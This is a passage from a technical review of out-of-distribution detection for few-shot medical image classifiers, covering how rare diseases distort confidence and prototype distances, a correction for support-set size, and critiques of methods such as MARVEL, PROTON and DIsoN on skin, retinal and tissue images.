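Here π<sub>k</sub> is the share of training images that show disease *k*, and *p*(*x*|*k*) is how likely the image would be if the patient had that disease. Suppose the training set contains only moles and dermatofibromas, with 20 mole images for every dermatofibroma image. An image that fits dermatofibroma 200 times better than mole gets a confidence of 200/220, or 0.91. An image that fits mole 200 times better gets 4,000/4,001, which is above 0.999. The two images are equally clear and the classifier labels both correctly, but a clinic that reviews every image with confidence below 0.95 would refer only the dermatofibroma. If an image fits dermatofibroma just ten times better, the classifier labels it a mole.

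The lower confidence is justified if the clinic's patients have the two conditions in the same proportions as the training set, because a rare diagnosis then needs stronger evidence. It causes problems when the clinic takes low confidence as a sign of an unlisted disease, or when the training set has few dermatofibromas only because people rarely photographed them.

Disease frequency also affects how the classifier labels images of unlisted diseases. If such an image fits both known conditions equally badly, the classifier calls it a mole with 95% confidence. In *Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection with Refined Separate Class Learning*, Feng, Ge and colleagues (2025) write that the main difficulties of long-tailed OOD detection are that models mistake rare-class images for OOD images and assign OOD images to common classes. In *Bayesian uncertainty estimation for detection of long-tailed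 and unseen conditions*, Rezaei, Näppi and colleagues (2023) base a method for medical images on the premise that rare classes get lower confidence, but they do not measure this effect.

A prototypical classifier only averages the images of each class, so it doesn't learn class frequencies from the support set. It still has a different problem with rare diseases.

### Why a rare disease looks farther away

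If embeddings vary independently with variance 1 in each of *d* dimensions, the squared distance from a genuine case to a prototype made of *K* images averages *d*(1 + 1/*K*), as derived earlier. In 512 dimensions, that average is 517 for the moles, which have 100 images, and 614 for the dermatofibromas, which have five.

Suppose the clinic sets one threshold for all diseases, chosen to accept 95% of moles. If the embeddings are Gaussian, the threshold is a squared distance of about 571. The average dermatofibroma lies beyond it, and the classifier wrongly flags about 87% of them. The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of images and for 20 dimensions, where the threshold is about 31.7.

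| Images of the disease | Average squared distance in 512 dimensions | Genuine cases flagged, 512 dimensions | Genuine cases flagged, 20 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 517 | 5% | 5% |
| 20 | 538 | 16% | 7% |
| 10 | 563 | 40% | 9% |
| 5 | 614 | 87% | 15% |
| 1 | 1,024 | almost 100% | 73% |

The number of dimensions determines how much distances vary from case to case. With exact class centres, the standard deviation of the squared distance is about 6% of its average in 512 dimensions and 32% in 20. Estimating each centre from five images raises the average by 20%, which is far outside the normal variation in 512 dimensions but well within it in 20. Real embeddings have correlated dimensions, so a network with 512 outputs may behave more like the 20-dimensional case, and a clinic would have to measure this to find out.

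The same error can also lead to a wrong diagnosis. Suppose the true centres of the two conditions are a squared distance of 100 apart in 512 dimensions. A dermatofibroma's average squared distance is 614 from its own prototype and 617 from the mole prototype, so the classifier calls about 46% of dermatofibromas moles. It almost never mistakes a mole for a dermatofibroma, because a mole's average squared distance is 517 from its own prototype and 714 from the other. With exact centres, it would almost never confuse the two. Softmax confidence would catch few of these errors, because the two squared distances typically differ by tens of units in one direction or the other, which is enough to push the confidence close to 1 whether the diagnosis is right or wrong.

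### Correcting the distance

The remedy is to divide each squared distance by the factor that inflated it:

$$D_k^{\text{corrected}}=\frac{D_k}{1+1/K_k}$$

*K<sub>k</sub>* is the number of support images of disease *k*. The averages of 517 and 614 both become 512, and a threshold of 566 flags 5% of genuine cases of either condition. The genuine dermatofibroma from the last example is now 512 from its own prototype and 611 from the mole prototype, so the classifier now diagnoses it correctly. The correction works with any covariance matrix, even if the dimensions are correlated, as long as the embeddings are Gaussian and every disease has the same matrix.

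Detection rates can still differ when false alarm rates are equal. Suppose an unlisted disease has the same spread as the nearest listed disease, and their centres are a squared distance of 100 apart. After the correction, the classifier catches about 89% of the unlisted disease's cases if the listed disease has 100 images, but only 79% if it has five.

The correction also makes the classifier accept images farther from a rare disease's prototype. The limit for dermatofibroma has to rise from 571 to 679 on the original scale for the classifier to accept genuine dermatofibromas as often as moles. The classifier used to flag an unfamiliar image at a distance of 650 from both prototypes, but it would now accept that image as a dermatofibroma.

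A rare disease may also vary more than a common one. If dermatofibromas have 20% more variance than moles in every direction, the corrected distances are again 20% too large, and the classifier flags about nine in ten genuine cases. Five images are too few to check this reliably. If they show only two patients, *K* is effectively closer to two, and the formula corrects too little. A separate threshold for each disease would avoid the formula, but five distances are too few to estimate where the most extreme 5% of genuine cases begin.

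### MARVEL's margins and experts

*MARVEL* addresses unequal class sizes during training. Anudeep and Sundaresan tested the method on retinal photographs, skin lesions and tissue from bowel cancer, adjusting each training set so that the most common class had 50 times as many images as the rarest. Only the retinal test comes close to a few-shot classifier, with 846 training images of 16 diseases and just four images of the rarest. The skin set had 6,585 images of six conditions, at least 72 of each, and the tissue set had 15,555 images of six types, at least 170 of each.

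The method uses margins from logit adjustment, a technique that Menon and colleagues proposed in *Long-tail learning via logit adjustment* (2021). When the network trains on an image of disease *y*, the program adds a margin to the logit of every other disease *c*:

$$\Delta_{yc}=\tau\log\frac{\pi_c}{\pi_y}$$

The constant τ sets the size of the margins. With τ = 1, when the program trains on a dermatofibroma image from the clinic's 20-to-1 collection, it adds log 20, or about 3.0, to the mole logit, so the network has to raise its dermatofibroma logit by another 3.0 to reach the same training loss. For a mole image, the program subtracts 3.0 from the dermatofibroma logit, which makes the image easier to fit. The program leaves the margins out when it diagnoses a new patient, so the rare disease keeps the advantage it gained in training.

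MARVEL trains three classifiers, called experts, on top of one shared image network, with τ set to 0, 1 and 2. If each learned its probabilities perfectly, the first would weight diseases by their frequency, the second would weight them equally and the third would weight them by the inverse of their frequency. MARVEL averages the three sets of probabilities to reach a diagnosis. The table shows this calculation for the two skin conditions.

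| Image | Probability of | τ = 0 | τ = 1 | τ = 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fits dermatofibroma 200 times better | Dermatofibroma | 0.909 | 0.995 | 0.9998 | 0.968 |
| Fits mole 200 times better | Mole | 0.9998 | 0.995 | 0.909 | 0.968 |
| Fits both equally | Mole | 0.952 | 0.5 | 0.048 | 0.5 |

In this idealised case, the classifier assigns the same confidence to equally clear images of the two conditions, and it no longer labels the ambiguous image a mole with high confidence. A real network with four training images of a disease will do much worse.

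The experts in MARVEL also differ from an ordinary cosine classifier because each disease has, besides a direction, a number that describes how tightly its images cluster. This number lets the boundaries between diseases curve. On the retinal images, this classifier reached 66.0% accuracy, compared with 58.6% for a simpler version that reduces to cosine similarity.

None of this tells the network what an unfamiliar image looks like. For that, Anudeep and Sundaresan fill half of every training batch with everyday photographs from ImageNet. Each of the three experts has an extra "outlier" class for these photographs. A fourth classifier, the outlier expert, is a single layer that learns only to separate the photographs from the medical images. The OOD score combines both sources:

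$$S(x)=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{3}\sum_{\tau=0}^{2}p_\tau(\text{outlier}\mid x)+q(\text{outlier}\mid x)\right)$$

If the three experts give the outlier class probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and the outlier expert gives 0.7, the score is (0.3 + 0.7)/2 = 0.5.

### Output scores against distance on the same network

Anudeep and Sundaresan also computed several standard scores on the trained MARVEL network. The table gives AUROCs for OOD detection, in per cent.

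| Score | Retina | Skin | Tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, as the paper labels it | 90.9 | 85.2 | 91.7 |
| Energy | 88.1 | 83.0 | 85.1 |
| Maximum logit | 86.9 | 81.6 | 84.6 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 71.5 | 68.2 | 73.1 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 69.8 | 69.9 | 72.3 |

Softmax scoring outperformed Mahalanobis distance by 17 to 19 points. Anudeep and Sundaresan argue that distance scores need compact, well-formed clusters, which rare diseases do not provide, while the boundaries between classes remain more reliable when class sizes are unequal. Scarcity can't fully explain the gap, because it was just as wide on the tissue set, where even the rarest type had 170 images.

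The paper marks the table's softmax row as its own score, which its formulas define as the probability that an image is an outlier, not the largest disease probability. The table therefore doesn't show that plain softmax confidence works best. A 5-shot classifier without an outlier class cannot compute the paper's score. The energy and maximum logit scores also come from a network trained on thousands of labelled outliers. Mahalanobis distance used an embedding from the same network, but its formula doesn't include what the outlier classifiers learned.

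Another experiment in the paper suggests how much the outliers contributed. Without the outlier expert, the AUROC fell to 79.6% on retina, 74.8% on skin and 80.3% on tissue, only 7 to 8 points above Mahalanobis distance. That version still had an outlier class in each of its three experts. Anthony and Kamnitsas found the opposite ranking when rulers and annotations were the unfamiliar feature, using a network trained without outliers and a distance taken from an early layer. Neither comparison included plain prototype distance, with or without a correction for class size.

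### New diseases remain hard to detect

The high AUROCs are averages over five kinds of unfamiliar image: new diseases, artificially damaged images, two groups of images from other sources, and everyday photographs. MARVEL scored between 99.9% and 100% on the photographs, but it had trained on similar ones, so these scores are weak evidence of how it would perform on a clinic's harder cases.

On new diseases, the AUROC was 59.9% for retina, 54.0% for skin and 69.2% for tissue. The FPR95 was 91%, 95% and 84%, respectively. At the retinal rate, the classifier would diagnose about 18 out of 20 patients with an unlisted retinal disease as if they had a listed one, compared with 19 if the detector guessed at random.

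Anudeep and Sundaresan compared MARVEL with four earlier methods for long-tailed data, all originally tested on everyday photographs. PASCL trains the network to pull images of the same rare class together and push them away from outlier images, omitting the common classes from this step. COCL adds one outlier class and uses logit adjustment. EAT uses several outlier classes, combines several classifiers and creates extra variations of the rare-class images. PATT gives rare classes more attention during training and adjusts their embeddings afterwards. The table lists the methods' AUROCs on new diseases, in per cent.

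| Method | Retina | Skin | Tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASCL | 54.8 | 44.7 | 53.6 |
| COCL | 53.2 | 49.2 | 52.4 |
| EAT | 58.7 | 47.8 | 62.5 |
| PATT | 50.1 | 53.4 | 55.8 |
| MARVEL | 59.9 | 54.0 | 69.2 |

COCL most clearly shows the limits of training on outlier photographs. It detected everyday photographs almost perfectly on all three datasets, but was near chance on new diseases. An outlier class trained on pictures of furniture and animals is unlikely to detect a skin cancer missing from the training classes.

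Another problem with the skin result is that the paper lists melanoma as both a known condition and a new one. One of these entries may be a misprint, because the skin collection has eight conditions and the list includes only seven, omitting squamous cell carcinoma. If melanoma really was in both groups, no score could have separated the known melanomas from the supposedly new ones. If half of the "new" images were melanomas that scored like any known lesion, with an AUROC of 50%, the AUROC on the other half would have been 58%, which is better than the overall 54% but still weak. The other new condition was the common mole, which a real dermatology classifier would certainly include among its known conditions.

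The methods also differed in how well they diagnosed the rare diseases they were trained on. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each disease, gives a disease with ten test images the same weight as one with a thousand. On the retinal set, PASCL had an accuracy of 48.5% and a balanced accuracy of 21.3%, and it diagnosed almost none of the rare-disease images correctly. MARVEL had an accuracy of 66.5% and a balanced accuracy of 50.5%. Training a classifier to separate rare diseases from outliers evidently does not ensure that it can tell the rare diseases from each other.

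### Two earlier studies of rare skin conditions

Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?*, treated rare diseases as out-of-distribution (OOD). They trained a classifier to name common skin conditions and to abstain on conditions too rare to learn properly, so flagging a genuine case of a rare disease counts as a correct answer.

Some rare conditions had enough images to serve as outliers in training. Roy and colleagues gave these conditions outlier classes of their own, so that one reject class did not have to cover many unrelated diseases. Their training loss, called hierarchical outlier detection, trains the network to identify the condition at a fine level and to tell rare conditions from common ones at a coarse level. For a new patient, the program can add up the probabilities of all the outlier classes. If three of them get 0.2, 0.15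 and 0.25, the total is 0.6, so the image looks more like a rare condition than a common one, although no single rare condition stands out. They tested the method on rare conditions that had not appeared in training, so their test is one of the closer matches to the Merkel cell carcinoma in the clinic.

A year later, Deval Mehta and colleagues kept the rare diseases as training classes and tried to help the network learn them better. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Long-tailed and Fine-grained Skin Lesion Images* (2022) combines two techniques and tests them on a collection of images of 65 skin conditions and on the public skin collection that MARVEL later used. The first is mixup, which blends two training images and their labels. An image that is 70% dermatofibroma and 30% keratosis gets both labels in the same proportions. Mehta's group blended images from the medium-sized and rare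 classes, which gave the network many more training examples of them. The second is prototype learning, which they used to separate diseases that look alike.

Mixup blends existing images but adds no new patients. If all five dermatofibroma images show forearms, every blend made from them will too. Mixup may therefore help the network place its decision boundaries without making the dermatofibroma prototype much more representative.

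### Methods tested on everyday photographs

Newer methods for long-tailed data try to choose better outliers or borrow information from similar images. Their tests use ordinary photographs, so it is uncertain how far the gains carry over to medicine.

Feng and colleagues treat the two confusions separately. For rare classes, training pulls images of the same class together and pushes them away from outliers. For common classes, it pulls outliers towards a prototype of their own and pushes them away from the common classes. A temperature controls how strongly training pulls and pushes. Earlier methods used one temperature for every class, but Feng and colleagues found that detection depended noticeably on this choice. Their method lowers the temperature during training, and lowers it most for the classes with the most images.

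They also select the outlier images instead of drawing them at random. The program checks how the classifier would sort each candidate, then uses equal numbers of images that resemble common classes, rare classes and neither. In their experiments, the selected outliers improved detection for several existing methods. For a dermatology classifier, the useful outliers would presumably be images of unlisted skin diseases, some resembling moles and some resembling dermatofibromas. Roy and colleagues had such images, but MARVEL used everyday photographs, which may be one reason it did so much worse on new diseases than on other unfamiliar images.

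In *Exploiting Inter-Sample Information for Long-tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Udayangani, Dolatabadi and colleagues (2025) use similar images to improve the embeddings of rare classes. They start from a network pretrained on a large, varied collection, since a network trained only on the imbalanced data is biased towards the common classes. They link each image to those with the most similar embeddings, then train a second network to update each image's embedding using those of its neighbours. One of their training sets, CIFAR100-LT, has 500 images of the most common class and five of the rarest. On this set, the false positive rate was 8.5 points lower than with the best earlier method, and accuracy on the rare classes was 13 points higher.

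Combining neighbours reduces random error much as averaging support images does. But the method also links new images to each other, so it works best with a batch. Udayangani and colleagues used test sets with the same number of images from every class, so rare-class images had neighbours from their own class. A clinic that sees one dermatofibroma a month might have only moles to link it to, and the update could then make it look more like a mole.

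### Needless referrals by disease frequency

A single false alarm rate for all known diseases can hide a higher rate among patients with rare ones. Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people with known diseases, 960 with common ones and 40 with rare ones. A threshold that accepts 95% of these cases flags 50 people for a clinician to review. If 20 of them have a rare disease, the detector flags half of all patients with rare diseases and about 3% of the others. FPR95 and AUROC would not reveal this, because rare diseases make up only 4% of the known cases.

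The medical studies come close to reporting this difference but don't give it directly. Anudeep and Sundaresan report accuracy separately for common, medium and rare classes, but pool all known diseases when they measure OOD detection. Roy and colleagues assign a penalty of 0.5 to each needless abstention, but do not separate common conditions from less common ones. Deval Mehta's group comes closest, reporting accuracy and average confidence for the common, medium and rare classes, but average confidence does not show how many patients fall below a given threshold.

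A useful report would state, for each group of diseases, what share of genuine cases the detector flags and how many of those the classifier had diagnosed correctly. Only the correctly diagnosed cases are needless referrals. If a classifier gets almost every rare disease wrong, as PASCL did on the retinal set, the clinic should want all those patients sent to a specialist. A method that improves accuracy on rare diseases could even increase needless referrals if its OOD score still flags cases that it now diagnoses correctly.

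Estimating how often a detector flags each rare disease would take more test images than most collections have. If a detector flags five of ten dermatofibromas, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 19% to 81%. Pooling all the rare diseases would narrow the interval, but the clinic would not know which diseases its classifier keeps sending for review.

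## What happens when the images come from another device, hospital or population?

When a known disease appears in an image from another device, scores that measure distance from real images tend to detect the change better than softmax confidence. Detecting the change helps patients only if it also makes the diagnosis less reliable. In a histopathology study, a prototypical classifier was about as accurate on four new scanners as on its original one, so flagging images from the new scanners would have sent mostly correct diagnoses for review. No few-shot medical study seems to have measured both accuracy and out-of-distribution detection for the same classifier across hospitals.

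### Should the classifier flag a known disease from a new device?

Researchers disagree about whether a good OOD detector should flag a phone picture of a melanoma that the classifier correctly labels "melanoma".

*Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) argues that an image of a known class should not count as out-of-distribution (OOD) just because it comes from a different domain, such as a new device or hospital. A model should work on images beyond its training data, so a benchmark that labels these images OOD penalises detectors for accepting cases the model ought to handle. In the paper's experiments, existing detectors relied so heavily on domain shift that they could easily mistake known classes for new ones. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a benchmark of everyday photographs, follows the same rule and counts a blurry photograph of a dog as in-distribution because it still shows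 a dog.

Some medical studies instead count these images as OOD. *Know Your Space* (2022) does this with all images from one hospital after training its detectors on tissue images from several others, and Anudeep and Sundaresan do it with images from other sources in their tests of MARVEL. The main argument for flagging such images is that nobody has checked the classifier on them, and its accuracy may have fallen. Hong and colleagues add that if developers can identify images with a domain shift, they can use them for further training to make the model more robust. This use does not require withholding a diagnosis.

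The better choice between prototype distance and softmax confidence can depend on whether the aim is to flag every image from a new device or to catch wrong diagnoses. Suppose a clinic receives 100 phone pictures of known diseases and the classifier gets 90 right. Prototype distance flags 80 of them, regardless of whether the diagnosis is right, so it catches eight of the ten errors and causes 72 needless reviews. Softmax confidence flags 20, including six of the errors, and causes 14 needless reviews. Distance is far better at flagging phone pictures, but it catches only two more errors than softmax confidence and causes 58 more needless reviews. If the classifier got only 40 of the pictures right, the same 80 flags would include 48 wrong diagnoses, and distance would look much more useful for catching errors.

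A clinic may not need either score to recognise a new device. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, point out that an image's metadata, the stored record of how and where it was taken, can reveal a new device or site but not a pen mark on the skin. The clinic could test its classifier on a sample of phone pictures and decide once whether to accept such pictures.

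### How PROTON combines the two scores

*PROTON* (Das, Wasalathilaka and colleagues, 2026) treats domain shift as something to flag. It adds prototype distance to a medical vision-language model without changing the model itself. The method is zero-shot, so it has no support set and builds its prototypes from the patients' images as they arrive.

For each new image, the model computes softmax confidence from the text descriptions as usual. If the confidence is at least 0.7, PROTON stores the image's embedding under the predicted disease, keeping only the 100 most recent embeddings per disease. Each disease's prototype is the average of its stored embeddings, rescaled to length 1. PROTON uses softmax confidence alone until every disease has at least five embeddings, then starts to use cosine distance to the nearest prototype.

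The final score is a weighted sum, and a higher value suggests a more unfamiliar image:

$$S=-\alpha\,\text{confidence}+(1-\alpha)\,D^{\cos}$$

Suppose α is 0.5. A familiar image with a confidence of 0.90 and a cosine distance of 0.1 scores −0.45 + 0.05 = −0.40. A shifted image with a confidence of 0.95 and a distance of 0.4 scores −0.475 + 0.20 = −0.275. PROTON therefore ranks the shifted image as less familiar, whereas softmax confidence alone would rank it as more familiar.

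The weight depends on *v*, the variance of softmax confidence over all the images so far:

$$\alpha=0.7-0.4\,\sigma\big(100\,(v-0.02)\big)$$

As before, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A variance of 0.02 weights both scores equally, and a variance of 0.05 lowers the weight on softmax confidence to 0.32. Das and colleagues expect shifted images to raise the variance because the model gives confident but wrong answers to them. PROTON would then rely more on distance.

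That explanation is hard to reconcile with the reason for building PROTON, which is that shifted and familiar images get almost the same softmax confidence. On eye photographs, the two confidence distributions overlapped by 88%. If they were identical, adding shifted images to the stream would not change the variance.

Another experiment also raises doubts about the variance rule, because it suggests that a nearly fixed weight works almost as well as one that adapts. When the constant 0.02 was replaced with values from 0.005 to 0.08, the average AUROC varied only from 69.8% to 71.2%. The eye test has two known classes, so softmax confidence lies between 0.5 and 1 and its variance cannot exceed 0.0625. With the constant at 0.08, the weight α would therefore stay between 0.64 and 0.70 for any set of images.

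### What PROTON gained

Das and colleagues tested PROTON on the eye images that Ju and colleagues had used, with FLAIR as the model. The known classes were normal eyes and diabetic retinopathy. The domain shift came from an ultra-wide-field camera, which captures much more of the retina than a standard one. The table gives AUROCs (%) for OOD detection as they added each part of the method.

| Version | Ultra-wide-field images | New eye diseases | Everyday photographs |
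|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence only | 42.4 | 53.9 | 76.4 |
| Prototype distance added, equal weights | 57.9 | 59.2 | 80.9 |
| Weights based on variance | 62.7 | 61.4 | 82.9 |
| Only confident images stored (full PROTON) | 66.3 | 62.7 | 84.5 |

On ultra-wide-field images, softmax confidence was worse than guessing, and adding prototype distance brought the largest gain. The table has no row for prototype distance alone, so it does not show whether softmax confidence adds anything to it.

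The gains were larger in two other fields. On chest X-rays, with pneumonia and normal lungs as the known classes, PROTON raised the AUROC under domain shift from 44.7% to 90.4%. On tissue images, with benign and malignant as the known classes, PROTON raised it from 45.3% to 84.2%. Das and colleagues do not describe the shifted images in either test, so it is unclear whether the shift was comparable to a change of scanner or much larger.

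A clinic that wants to accept known diseases from any device needs shifted and familiar images to get similar scores, which means an AUROC near 50%. By that standard, softmax confidence at 44.7% is close to ideal on X-rays, while PROTON at 90.4% would raise many false alarms.

Even a clinic that wants the alarm would find it unreliable on eye images. PROTON's FPR95 for ultra-wide-field images was 69.3%, which by the definition used so far means it would accept about two thirds of them. However, the paper's precision figures appear to treat OOD images as the positives. If FPR95 does too, catching 95% of the ultra-wide-field images would require reviewing about two thirds of the ordinary ones.

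### When most images are unfamiliar

PROTON needs familiar images to build useful prototypes. Its AUROC on ultra-wide-field images was 67.4% when familiar images made up 90% of the stream, 58.5% when they made up 30%, and 50.9% when they made up 10%. That last result was still better than softmax confidence, at 42.4%, but too close to chance to be useful.

Storing only confident predictions cannot keep many ultra-wide-field images out of the prototypes, because the model is confident about those too, although Das and colleagues say this rule excludes unfamiliar images. If familiar and shifted images passed the confidence test equally often, a stream with 10% familiar images would produce prototypes made from 90% shifted images, and shifted images would then lie close to the prototypes.

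The same thing would happen if a clinic replaced its camera. After 100 confident predictions per disease, every stored embedding would come from the new camera, and PROTON would treat that camera's images as in-distribution. This might suit a clinic that wants PROTON to accept the new images, but it would happen even if many of those predictions were wrong.

Prototypes from a support set would not drift in this way, because they stay the same until somebody updates them. The dermatology clinic has five images of each disease, the number PROTON needs before it uses distance, so the clinic could start PROTON with its own images. Das and colleagues did not test this, and their results do not show how well five-shot prototypes would work.

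### Stronger rivals on the same eye images

Scores that used labelled familiar images did better than PROTON on the ultra-wide-field images. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 68.6% and nearest-neighbour distance 70.8%, compared with 66.3% for PROTON. Das and colleagues do not say how many labelled images these scores used, so they may not outperform PROTON with only 25 labelled images.

These results help explain why maximum logit, which measures distance from the text descriptions, did so badly in Ju and colleagues' test. Adding PROTON's image prototypes raised its AUROC on these images from 42.8% to 62.5%. The camera that took a picture apparently has little effect on the picture's distance from a description of diabetic retinopathy, but much more on its distance from real photographs. Maximum logit's poor results may therefore not apply to a clinic that builds its prototypes from images.

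Better descriptions helped even more. With Ju and colleagues' hierarchical prompts, which describe each disease at five levels of clinical detail, softmax confidence alone reached an AUROC of 87.7% on these images, and adding PROTON raised it only slightly, to 88.4%. However, the descriptions came from medical experts and a language model. With one level of detail instead of five, the AUROC was 65.6%, and on everyday photographs it was 52.2%, compared with 76.4% for plain disease names.

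Das and colleagues also used the two scores to guess what kind of shift an image had. They treated an image as a domain shift if it lay far from every prototype but the model gave it high confidence, and the clinic would then retake the picture. Images with low confidence would be sent to a specialist or rejected. When they sorted images into domain shift, new disease and far OOD, the average F1 score, which combines precision and the share of each group found, was 0.70 out of 1. A new disease can also lie far from the prototypes and get high confidence, so a patient with Merkel cell carcinoma might get a second photograph instead of a biopsy.

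### One set of tissue slides, several scanners

Kuritcyn and colleagues digitised the same 30 test slides of colon cancer several times, so any change in accuracy had to come from the digitisation. They used the scanner that had produced the training images, four other automatic scanners, and a microscope with a camera that somebody moved across each slide by hand. They deliberately chose poor settings for the manual version.

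A network trained without artificial colour changes lost an average of 25 percentage points of accuracy on the other versions, and an ordinary classifier lost 41. Adding colour changes and blur during training brought both back to about 90% accuracy on all the automatic scanners, but accuracy still fell on the manual version. Whether a new scanner should trigger an alarm therefore depends on the network's training as well as on how different the images look.

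At 90% accuracy, an alarm that flagged every image from a new scanner would produce nine needless reviews for every wrong diagnosis it caught. But Kuritcyn and colleagues did not measure rejection or any OOD score, so it is unclear whether prototype distance would have raised this alarm. The artificial colour changes may have trained the network to place images from different scanners close together. A new scanner may also add a similar amount to an image's distance from every prototype, which would leave the diagnosis unchanged but make every image look unfamiliar.

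Using prototypes from a different scanner changed accuracy by an average of only 1.8 points compared with the original prototypes. The improvement from using matching prototypes was largest for the manual version, which suggests that replacing the support images with some from a difficult device could be an easy way to improve accuracy on it. However, these prototypes were far better estimates than a five-shot classifier would have, because each tissue class had 1,000 image patches and three prototypes.

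When the images came from another hospital, the prototypical classifier had a problem that its overall accuracy did not show. The table gives its results in per cent. Tumour recall is the share of tumour patches that the classifier recognised.

| Source of the slides | Overall accuracy | Tumour recall |
|---|---|---|
| Erlangen, where the training slides came from | 92.2 | 94 |
| Regensburg | 93.7 | 73 |
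| Frankfurt | 93.3 | 91 |
| Cancer Genome Atlas, from several hospitals | 91.1 | 75 |

In Regensburg, the classifier missed 27% of tumour patches even though its overall accuracy was slightly higher than in Erlangen. The Regensburg figure comes from only 16 slides and has a margin of error of 17 points. Recall was especially low on slides with tumour subtypes, such as mucinous cancer with signet-ring cells, that were rare in the training set and absent from the images used for the prototypes.

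Kuritcyn and colleagues suggest OOD detection when a clinic cannot collect examples of every tumour subtype, and the missing subtypes are the cases that most need to be flagged. A useful score must flag an unfamiliar tumour without also flagging ordinary tissue from an unfamiliar scanner. A high AUROC for detecting new hospitals would not show that it can do this.

### Comparing a patient's image with the training images

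Wagner, Saha and colleagues (2025) argue in *DIsoN* that class averages and other summaries lose details of the training images. Their method instead compares each new image with the training images themselves, by training a network to separate the two. An image that the network quickly learns to separate is probably unfamiliar, since images that resemble the training images tend to take more rounds. The stronger version compares the new image only with training images of the disease that the classifier has predicted.

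The training images can stay with the developer, because the developer and the hospital exchange only the networks' parameters. In each round, the hospital trains one copy of the network on the patient's image, and the developer trains another on the training images. They then combine the two copies, giving the developer's a weight of 0.8 and the hospital's 0.2. Training stops when the combined network has recognised the patient's image in five successive checks and correctly classifies at least 85% of the training images.

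The table gives AUROCs for OOD detection, in per cent. PALM trains the embedding network with several prototypes per class. Wagner and colleagues applied Mahalanobis distance to its embeddings, so the PALM results are not for plain prototype distance.

| Unfamiliar images | Softmax confidence | Mahalanobis distance | PALM | DIsoN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays with pacemakers | 63.4 | 55.5 | 69.9 | 83.9 |
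| Skin images with rulers | 61.5 | 72.7 | 76.2 | 88.0 |
| Breast ultrasound with annotations | 54.3 | 60.8 | 59.6 | 66.6 |
| Tissue from seven other sources, average | 55.2 | 63.2 | 64.5 | 69.0 |

DIsoN did best in all four rows. Mahalanobis distance beat softmax confidence in three but did worse on pacemakers, so a distance score is not always better. Because the tissue average combines new scanners and staining methods with new tumour types, it does not show how well any method detects a new scanner. Wagner and colleagues did not include the all-layer Mahalanobis distance, which had detected a change of scanner alone almost perfectly in Gutbrod and colleagues' test.

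DIsoN takes between 40 seconds and 4 minutes per image, which a dermatology clinic could probably tolerate. The small training set of a few-shot classifier is a larger obstacle. DIsoN's chest X-ray test had more than 20,000 training images, and even its skin test had over 1,200. With five melanoma images, a network could probably learn to separate almost any new image from them within a few rounds. Wagner and colleagues saw a similar problem when they trained without random crops and other changes to the images. The network memorised each skin image so quickly that familiar and unfamiliar ones took about the same number of rounds to separate, and the AUROC was 14 points lower.

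These tests also do not show how many of the flagged images the classifiers misdiagnosed. To examine this for ink marks on skin, Anthony and colleagues trained classifiers on 25,266 ink-free skin images to separate malignant from benign lesions, then tested them on images with ink. Accuracy fell by 20 points with purple ink and by 9 with black. Yet Mahalanobis distance detected both colours less well than red ink, which appeared in 22 images, compared with 1,481 for purple and 839 for black.

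Their explanation is that a change in ink colour moves an embedding mainly along directions in which the training embeddings already vary widely, and Mahalanobis distance gives little weight to such directions. Across skin images with ink or colour charts, the AUROC of scores based on inner layers was on average 7.1 points lower for colours unlike the lesion than for similar ones, while the difference for scores based on the network's output was 1.5 points. Across the four ink colours, the loss of accuracy correlated only weakly with the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance (0.39), and with so few colours even this could be chance.

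### A guardrail for skin type

Domain shift can also come from differences between patients. In *Enabling safe AI deployment*, Bouzon, Magesk and colleagues cite an earlier study in which skin classifiers' sensitivity, the share of diseased cases they catch, was 69% on the lightest skin and 23% on the darkest. They propose a guardrail that detects darker skin before the image reaches a diagnostic program. It uses the Fitzpatrick scale, which sorts skin into six types by its reaction to the sun, and treats types V and VI as outside the program's safe range.

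The guardrail first excludes the lesion and selects a square patch of healthy skin. A network turns the patch into an embedding and compares it with 20 prototypes for skin types I to IV and 20 for types V and VI. Each prototype is a real training image close to the centre of a cluster, rather than an average. The five nearest prototypes vote on the skin type, and a clinician can look at them to check the decision. Without the step that isolates healthy skin, the network matched images by rulers, surgical ink and moles.

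On the test images, the guardrail correctly classified 94.3% of images of skin types I to IV and 82.2% of images of types V and VI. These percentages are consistent with 82 of 87 images and 37 of 45, so it would have let through eight of the 45 images with darker skin. With so few images, the true miss rate could be considerably higher or lower.

Although the guardrail uses prototypes, it is an ordinary two-class classifier trained on labelled images of both groups. It does not measure how unfamiliar an image is, so it would assign even a chest X-ray to one of the two groups. Its task is easier than OOD detection because its developers knew in advance which patients to look for.

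Bouzon and colleagues did not test whether the guardrail improves diagnosis. Even a perfect version would refer every patient with darker skin, including those the program would have diagnosed correctly. That may be justified when sensitivity is 23%, but these patients then get no benefit from the program. A clinic with a prototypical classifier could instead add support images of each disease on darker skin, perhaps with separate prototypes, and then check whether accuracy is high enough to accept those patients.

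### Few-shot tests across datasets

Few-shot studies of domain shift have mostly measured whether the classifier stays accurate. *ABO-Med* (2026) trains a few-shot method on images of breast tissue or cervical smears and tests it on a different collection of breast tissue images, using three, five or ten images for each of three classes. Its accuracy was 2.16% higher than the best competing method's when both collections showed breast tissue and 10.64% higher when the training images were smears. These results do not measure whether the method can detect when it has failed to adapt.

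Rahman, Imam and colleagues (2025) tuned a vision-language model with 16 images per class in *Decoupling Clinical and Class-Agnostic Features for Reliable Few-Shot Adaptation under Shift*. Their method, DRiFt, separates the image features that matter for the diagnosis from those that reflect how the image was taken. In one test, a skin classifier was 57.3% accurate on its own dataset and 17.8% accurate on two others. A clinic using such a classifier would want an alarm for every image from elsewhere, whereas a laboratory using Kuritcyn and colleagues' tissue classifier would not.

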